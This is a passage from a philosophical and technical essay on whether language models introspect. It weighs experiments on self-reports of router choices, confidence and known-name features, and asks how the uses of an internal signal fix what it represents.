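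Geiping requires that the reported state exist independently of the report, that it not be visible in the text, and that natural changes in it change the report even when the text stays the same. During training, the correct label always came from the model's current activations, since changes to the weights can change the router's choices. Training also gave less weight to examples where the most common answer for each word would be correct. This discouraged the models from memorizing, for instance, which expert usually handles "cat".

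The models learned to report most of the states tested, including the router's choice and the uncertainty about the next token, but not the leading expert's share of the total routing weight. When training changed the router's choice for a word, the reports mostly followed the new choice. This is better than repeating an old label, but training could have changed the router and the reports separately, just as fine-tuning could change M and the support separately.

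Rounding errors provide a better test. When two experts are nearly tied, tiny numerical differences between processing a conversation alone and in a batch with others sometimes change which expert a model uses for the same word. The trained models' reports usually named one of the two tied experts, but matched the router's choice only by chance. In these cases the reports failed Geiping's third requirement, and may have come from a separate calculation of which experts suit the word.

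That can't explain all of the results. When Geiping changed the router's choice directly, models that had completed both stages of training reported the new choice more often than chance in most versions of the test, except when the change replaced the top expert with a random one. So the reports probably depend partly on what the router did and partly on what one would expect it to do.

Theories that base content on what training selected strongly support reading these reports as about the router, because training rewarded reports that matched the router's choices. A consumer-based theory could accept this reading even if the word fed the router and the report separately. Neander's theory emphasizes what the producing mechanism is sensitive to, so it would treat a report based only on the word as being about the word. Geiping doesn't require a dedicated monitoring circuit, and thinks distinguishing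 one from a parallel calculation is as hard as establishing introspection in the first place.

### Trying the question again

A model can also describe an earlier state accurately by recreating it. *Looking Inward* calls this self-simulation. The models in that study had to predict a property of the reply they would give to a prompt, such as its second character. Given "Near the summits of Mount", a model might compute "Fuji" in its middle layers and then find in later layers that the second character is "u". To do this, the model only has to represent a word and its letters.

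Each model predicted its own replies much more accurately than the other model did. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own replies with 48.5% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o predicted its own replies with 49.4% accuracy, compared with 36.6% for Llama. More data seemed unlikely to close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving meaningfully after 10,000 examples.

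After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to behave differently, its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7%, though it hadn't been trained to predict the new behavior. This fits self-simulation, because a model that works out its reply with changed weights will tend to get the changed reply. The models' failures also fit self-simulation. When they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. A model may be able to work out one word before replying, but it can't easily work out a whole review.

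The replies in these experiments were hypothetical, so there was no past state to consult. The same process could also answer a question about a real past state. If a model were asked whether it had been unsure about a birth year, it could try to recall the year again and report how spread out its support was on the second attempt. The two attempts would usually agree because the network and the question were the same. The report would then be accurate, but it would depend on the new state rather than the earlier one.

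### Facts stored in the weights

A model could also have learned that it tends to be wrong about obscure people. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested models' knowledge of such general tendencies in the experiment on invented people's preferences. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each learned from 5,000 choices, 50 for each of 100 people. After this training, the weights that explained the models' choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87.

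In separate conversations, the models made their choices and reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. When reporting, they could not read their earlier choices or use the keys and values stored while making them. The information had to come from the models' parameters, either through the stored description that Plunkett and colleagues consider possible or through a new simulation of the choices.

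Training on correct reports for half of the people improved reports about the other half. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. For 100 new people whose preferences the models had never learned, it rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This second improvement is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the models had to use common sense to decide which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer, and they could have used the same common sense to work out which features would matter to him.

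Lindsey cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which a model learned to take risks through a single steering vector and could still describe itself as risk-seeking. This makes it less likely, at least in this case, that the model relied on a separately stored fact about itself. But the vector might have promoted both risky choices and words about risk, so the result does not establish that the model examined its own tendencies.

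### One change for each source

Researchers could separate the four sources by changing one at a time. Suppose a model answers "1950" with concentrated support and later reports that it was sure. The table gives the report we should expect after each change if the model relied on only one source.

| What changes | Its own words | Stored values from the question | A second attempt | A stored fact |
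|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone adds "I'm only guessing" to the answer | Unsure | Sure | Sure | Sure |
| An intervention spreads the support during the first answer, with the text held fixed | Sure | Unsure | Sure | Sure |
| An intervention spreads the support only during the later report | Sure | Sure | Unsure | Sure |
| Training teaches the model that it is bad at birth years | Sure | Sure | Sure | Unsure |

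The first change, editing the answer, leaves the keys and values at the question as they were because tokens attend only to earlier positions. With the second, the model might attempt the question again using the altered values from the original question, so the researcher should repeat the question without the intervention before asking for the report. If the model still reports that it was unsure, the report is less likely to come from a second attempt.

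*Latent Introspection* makes the second kind of change for concepts. The text and the weights were the same in both conditions, so neither the transcript nor stored facts can explain the difference between them. Kumaran and colleagues did something similar for confidence reports with their swaps at the line break. Plunkett's experiment rules out the transcript in a different way, because the conversation contained no earlier choices.

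A model might combine several sources, in which case each change would have a partial effect. Even a clear result from the second change would not show whether the stored value was a relay.

### Inference from one's own output

If a model reads its own words and correctly infers something about its internal workings, some philosophers would call that introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan point out that on some theories, people discover their own mental states much as they discover other people's. That is why their definition of introspection doesn't require privileged access.

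Even this definition excludes some self-reports. When Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and described its creative process, it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. Comsa and Shanahan think the description mostly imitated what human writers say. They accept the temperature case because the temperature setting affects the model's words, which in turn affect its report.

Song and colleagues do require privileged access. They argue that a model wouldn't meet this requirement by generating and assessing the text internally either, because an outsider could prompt the model for a sample and assess that. Lindsey also prefers a stricter definition and would call the predictions in *Looking Inward* "self-modeling" because they concern what a model would do rather than its current state.

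Zakharova raises a different objection in *Missing the Subject*. Someone who feels pain can't be mistaken about who is in pain, which philosophers call immunity to error through misidentification. A model that infers a high temperature from a strange sentence it wrote lacks this immunity, because the sentence would support the same conclusion about any other system that wrote it. Zakharova also argues that models lack a persisting subject to introspect, and that self-monitoring is too common in complex systems to count as introspection.

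The misidentification objection is convincing for temperature, but it doesn't apply directly to injections that leave no trace in the text. Reports of such injections can still have the same weakness for another reason. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, an injection into Qwen often led it to report that someone had injected a thought into a different model.

The source of a report doesn't determine what the report is about. A doctor who infers from her own blood test that she is anaemic has a belief about her own blood, even though a colleague could have reached the same conclusion from the same test. Similarly, a model could represent a fact about itself by inferring its sampling temperature from its own sentences, while a model that attends to its earlier activations might represent only the question it was answering.

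## Which parts of a model use the signal, and for what

On the consumer-based account, M is about the model's support for candidate answers if M helps later parts of the network perform their functions because it corresponds to that support. In a transformer, these consumers are the later attention heads and layers whose outputs depend on M. On Pain and Mann's view, training can give them functions, because reinforcement learning and other selection processes can do what natural selection does for animals. Success means a lower loss when the model is trained to predict the next token, and a higher reward when it is trained by reinforcement learning.

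### How training selects a use

Suppose that M is 1 when high and 0 when low, and that a later layer adds wM to the model's score for declining to answer. The model declines with probability p. In a fine-tuning example, let y be 1 if the target reply declines and 0 if it answers. One step of gradient descent changes the weight by

Δw = η(y − p)M,

where η is the learning rate. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the model chooses y itself and receives a reward R, and the change also depends on how R compares with the average reward R̄:

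Δw = η(R − R̄)(y − p)M.

Either way, the connection grows stronger if declining when M was high matched the target or earned more reward than usual. This resembles how evolution shaped the monkeys' responses to alarm calls. But why declining was the right response depends on how the developers set the targets. If they trained the model to decline questions it had previously got wrong, M helped by indicating those questions. If annotators wrote a refusal for every name they had never heard of, M helped by indicating obscure names, regardless of what the model knew about them.

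Next-token prediction creates different uses for the signal. Suppose a text is about to give a birth year that the model hasn't learned, and 50 years are equally likely. Spreading the prediction evenly gives a loss of ln 50, or about 3.9, while putting 90% on one year gives an average loss of about 6.1. A mechanism that flattens the prediction when the model lacks the fact would therefore lower the loss, and whether it helped would depend on whether the model knew the fact. In 2024, Stolfo and colleagues described neurons that could do this, because they spread or sharpen a prediction by rescaling the final activation. Models learn to do this imperfectly. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that hallucinations about unfamiliar people emerge at the same time as knowledge of the people in the training data.

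Next-token prediction rewards a model for predicting "I don't know" when the writer wouldn't know, much more than when the model itself doesn't know. This may be why one of the "unknown" directions responds to news items about unexplained fires.

### Joint training and shared directions

The producer of M and its consumers can each have their own function even though gradient descent trains them together. Calling and listening in the monkeys also evolved together, yet each has its own function. Joint training is a problem only if it leaves no separate consumer to identify.

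It is more worrying that many parts of a model can use the same direction. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four similar questions: one about something fictional or unknowable, one that was unsafe to answer, and an answerable version of each. In six models, the average shift in activation from answerable to unanswerable questions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 with the shift from safe to unsafe ones. A probe trained on the safety questions also separated answerable from unanswerable knowledge questions with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on the knowledge questions separated safe from unsafe ones with only 58% to 63% accuracy.

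A layer that reads the shared part of these shifts helps the model decline a request for a real person's private phone number, and this help doesn't depend on how spread out the model's support is. The shared part more plausibly means "decline this request", and it could even concern only the wording. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks a refusal direction into features and finds that only one has the causal effect, which it produces by promoting "As", the word that begins refusals. A direction for M therefore has to come from before the reasons for declining merge, or from what remains after removing the shared part.

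### Known and unknown names

The features Ferrando and colleagues found for known and unknown names are a good test case because they occur early and appear to affect whether a model declines to answer. The team asked small Gemma models for facts about players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, then looked for features that were active on one group and not the other in all four categories. The labels were thus based on the model's performance rather than on how many documents mention the name.

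The "unknown" features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. This suggests that the features depend on what was in the training data rather than on public fame. The test can't separate a response to an unfamiliar title from a response to missing facts, because new songs involve both.

The attention heads that retrieve facts and the mechanism that makes the chat model decline to answer could both use these features. The heads attend less to a name when the "unknown" feature is high, which might help if there are no facts to retrieve. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, attributes to Anthropic the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default and that known-name features suppress this response. If so, the mechanism for declining uses the known-name signal, and a familiar name could lead to a hallucination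 when the model lacks the relevant facts.

Suppose training gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If q is the chance that the model's answer is right, declining scores 1 − 2q points more than answering, on average.

| Question about | Name | Support | Chance of a right answer | Gain from declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person the model knows nothing about | Obscure | Spread | 5% | 0.9 |
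| The minor poet | Obscure | Peaked | 95% | −0.9 |
| The celebrity who lied about her age | Common | Split | 50% | 0 |
| A celebrity with a widely copied false date | Common | Peaked | 5% | 0.9 |

Declining gains points when the answer is likely to be wrong. Neither obscurity nor spread support predicts that gain in every row. With these rewards, the content is again "my answer will be wrong". If the developers' answer key contained the same false date, declining would lose points in the last row, and the relevant condition would become "my answer will be marked wrong".

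If the model had known every famous person in training and no obscure ones, the rewards would have been the same whether M tracked the person's obscurity or the model's ignorance, so they could not determine which of the two M represents. On Shea's theory, M might still represent ignorance. On Neander's, the answer would depend on which of the two the mechanism producing M responds to.

Suppose developers teach the model an obscure person's birth year, but M stays high and the model still declines to give it. If M means "I can't answer this", M is wrong. If it means "the name is obscure", M is still correct, and the fault lies in the part of the model that uses M, which relies on a correlation that no longer holds. "I can't answer this" is the better interpretation if training favored declining because the model lacked answers.

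However, teaching a model new facts can disturb old ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model's accuracy on known facts left out of the fine-tuning data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training contained no new facts. Researchers should therefore teach few facts at once and check that the model can still answer questions about other people.

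### Whether the model uses these features

A feature can't get its content from a part of the model that doesn't use it. Steering is weak evidence of use, because it may set the feature to values far outside its natural range. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) retested two of Ferrando's features in Gemma 2 2B. Strong steering with the "unknown" feature raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. Setting the feature to a high but natural value at the name raised that share by only 1.5 percentage points, with a margin of error that includes zero.

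They then paired questions about known and unknown names and ran three tests. Installation copies the signal's value from the unknown name into the question about the known one, and removal does the reverse. Rescue makes an earlier change that affects both the signal and the behavior, then restores only the signal. For installation and removal, the table gives the share of the natural difference in declining that followed the signal. For rescue, it gives the share of the earlier change's effect that restoring the signal reversed.

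| Signal | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, "unknown" feature | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not tested |
| Gemma, "known" feature | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not tested |
| Gemma, average difference between known and unknown | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, average difference between known and unknown | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

None of the four effects for the published features differed clearly from zero. The average differences had larger effects. In Llama, installing the signal was nearly enough to make the model decline, but removing it had little effect, perhaps because other activations carried the same information. In Gemma, removing it had a larger effect than installing it.

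The mechanism for declining may still use the features despite these results. Ferrando and colleagues prevented every part of the network from writing along the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. Che and Li changed the signal at only one layer and token. In Che and Li's control experiment, removing a well-established refusal direction at one place lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it everywhere lowered them by 45. But removing a direction everywhere affects every part of the network that uses it, so this method can't identify which parts matter.

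Another of their experiments replaced common names with naturally occurring rare aliases. Across 500 pairs, Gemma answered 11.2 points more accurately when a question used the common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" for a video game, than when it used the alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole activation from the common name into the question with the alias recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying the "known" feature alone recovered none. The feature tracks familiarity but, at least by itself, doesn't give the model access to the facts.

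*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap. A probe separated real from invented things perfectly in Gemma 2 2B, yet steering along a direction built from the same contrast made the model refuse less often. Many of the invented names, such as "Norlandia", sound made up, so the probe may partly have detected odd spelling. The detection directions were nearly perpendicular to a direction that promotes refusals, but this is weak evidence that nothing uses the signal, because a layer can read one direction and write to another.

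### Confidence and the decision to abstain

Signals of confidence in a particular answer may have clearer uses than signals about names. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes four phases of experiments with multiple-choice trivia. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 four-option questions, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice. The researchers then gave it the same questions with an added option to abstain, which it chose 57% of the time.

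Confidence from the first phase predicted abstention well. A rise of 0.1 lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Each question's difficulty for GPT-4o, measured as the share of 20 attempts it got right with the options in varying orders, added little to the prediction once confidence was taken into account (p = 0.053). This is good evidence that abstention depends on more than general difficulty, though 20 attempts give only a rough measure of difficulty.

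In the third phase, they steered Gemma 3 27B with vectors at most 6% as long as the activations, far smaller than those in Ferrando's experiments. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when steered most strongly toward low confidence, and 7.0% of the time when steered most strongly toward high confidence. A mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the routes that might produce it, attributed 67% of the change to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model used its confidence.

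The 67% figure is less informative than it seems. The model chooses the most probable option, so it abstains exactly when the fifth option is more probable than each of the other four. The analysis measured the shift in confidence as the change in this same margin between the fifth option and the others. The steering vector came from comparing questions with large and small margins, so it too may partly represent a tendency to abstain. The steering shows that a modest change inside the model can control abstention, but not that the change acts through a separate representation of confidence.

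Whether abstaining helped depends on the penalty for wrong answers. In the same results, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions under the strongest low-confidence steering and got 59.2% of those right. Under the strongest high-confidence steering, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right, so the extra answers were right about half the time. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses one, abstaining from those extra questions gained almost nothing. If a wrong answer loses two points, abstaining gained about 0.29 points per question asked. The prompt included the phrase "better to be safe than sorry", which suggests a larger penalty for errors.

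In the last phase, the instructions told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a threshold. GPT-4o's behavior roughly followed the rule

T₅₀ = 1.80C − 97.6,

where C is its confidence in percent and T₅₀ is the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain. At 80% confidence, T₅₀ was about 46%, so the model was too cautious. But confidence and the threshold had similar effects, which suggests that the model can put the same confidence to different uses. A signal that simply meant "abstain" would not explain this so well.

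Evidence about other behaviors is more limited. The paper cites earlier work in which internal confidence predicted whether a model changed its answer, but describes that evidence as correlational. Braun and colleagues made models hesitate by steering along directions for doubt. This shows that the directions can affect hedging, but not that models normally use them to hedge.

### A procedure for the consumer test

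To find out what M is about from its uses, researchers could follow these steps:

1. Record M on ordinary questions, and use only values from that range in the later steps.
2. Find the users. For one later head or layer at a time, replace M in that component's input with M's value from a matched question, and check whether its output changes. Every other component keeps the original value.
3. Work out what each user does with M, such as declining, hedging or repeating recall.
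4. Give one user a high M and then a low M on the same question, and measure the difference in reward or loss.
5. Compare these differences across questions that vary in only one candidate condition: the obscurity of the name, the spread of the support or the correctness of the answer.
6. Repeat the comparison with questions and rewards like those on which the user was trained.

The best candidate for what M represents is the condition that best explains when a high M helps. This last step matters because a part of the model that uses M may do something in an experiment that training never rewarded.

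The fifth step needs carefully matched questions. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) compares well-known names with obscure real names and invented ones, which helps to separate how odd a name looks from how little the model knows about it. The number of tokens in a name still partly distinguished known athletes from invented ones, with an AUROC of up to 0.68, so researchers would also have to match names by token count.

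Kumaran and colleagues have traced in some detail how one part of a model uses the signal. When Gemma 3 27B rates its confidence in an answer, the position where it gives the rating reads the signal stored at the line break after the answer. Steering works best at layers 21 to 25 at the line break and at layers 30 to 35 at the rating position. Replacing the line break's activation with an average only partly disrupted the ratings, which may mean that other positions carry the same information. In the second step, a part of the model that uses M might likewise seem not to depend on it because it also has a copy of the information.

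The remaining steps would be to determine when the rating helps. If training rewarded ratings that matched the facts, the rating's content would be "my answer is right", as with the image-classifying networks of Webb and colleagues. If a mechanism uses the rating to flatten a prediction, the content is more likely to be about the model's own state, because flattening helps when the model hasn't learned the fact, even if everybody else knows it.

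### Control without a higher-order representation

A model could abstain at the right times without representing its confidence. Suppose abstaining always has a score of 2 and the model picks the option with the highest score. When it knows the answer, the other options might score 5, 0, 0 and 0, so it answers. When it doesn't, they might all score 1, so it abstains. Steering that raised or lowered the answers' scores would change how often it abstained, and an instruction to be more careful could raise the score for abstaining. Confidence would control behavior even though nothing in the network was about confidence. Carruthers's explanation of the monkeys that chose the safe reward has the same form.

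Competition between answers doesn't easily explain one result in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. The researchers separately asked the models to rate their confidence in words. These ratings were worse than the answer probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, yet they helped to predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for those probabilities and the question's difficulty. Something else seems to affect the decision to abstain. It might be an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, which need not be about another activation, and the paper acknowledges that the pattern doesn't establish a second-order interpretation.

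Singh and colleagues treat such uses as evidence but not proof. They draw on Ramsey's requirement that calling a state a representation should explain something that calling it a reliable cause does not. Saying that M has higher-order content would explain more if several consumers read M and each helped under the same internal condition. It would also predict what happens with a new consumer. Suppose developers connect M to a search tool the model has never used, so that the model looks up an answer whenever M is high. If M is about the support, the searches should be most useful when the support is spread, including for famous people. If M is about the name instead, the model would search needlessly for the minor poet and fail to look up the celebrity.
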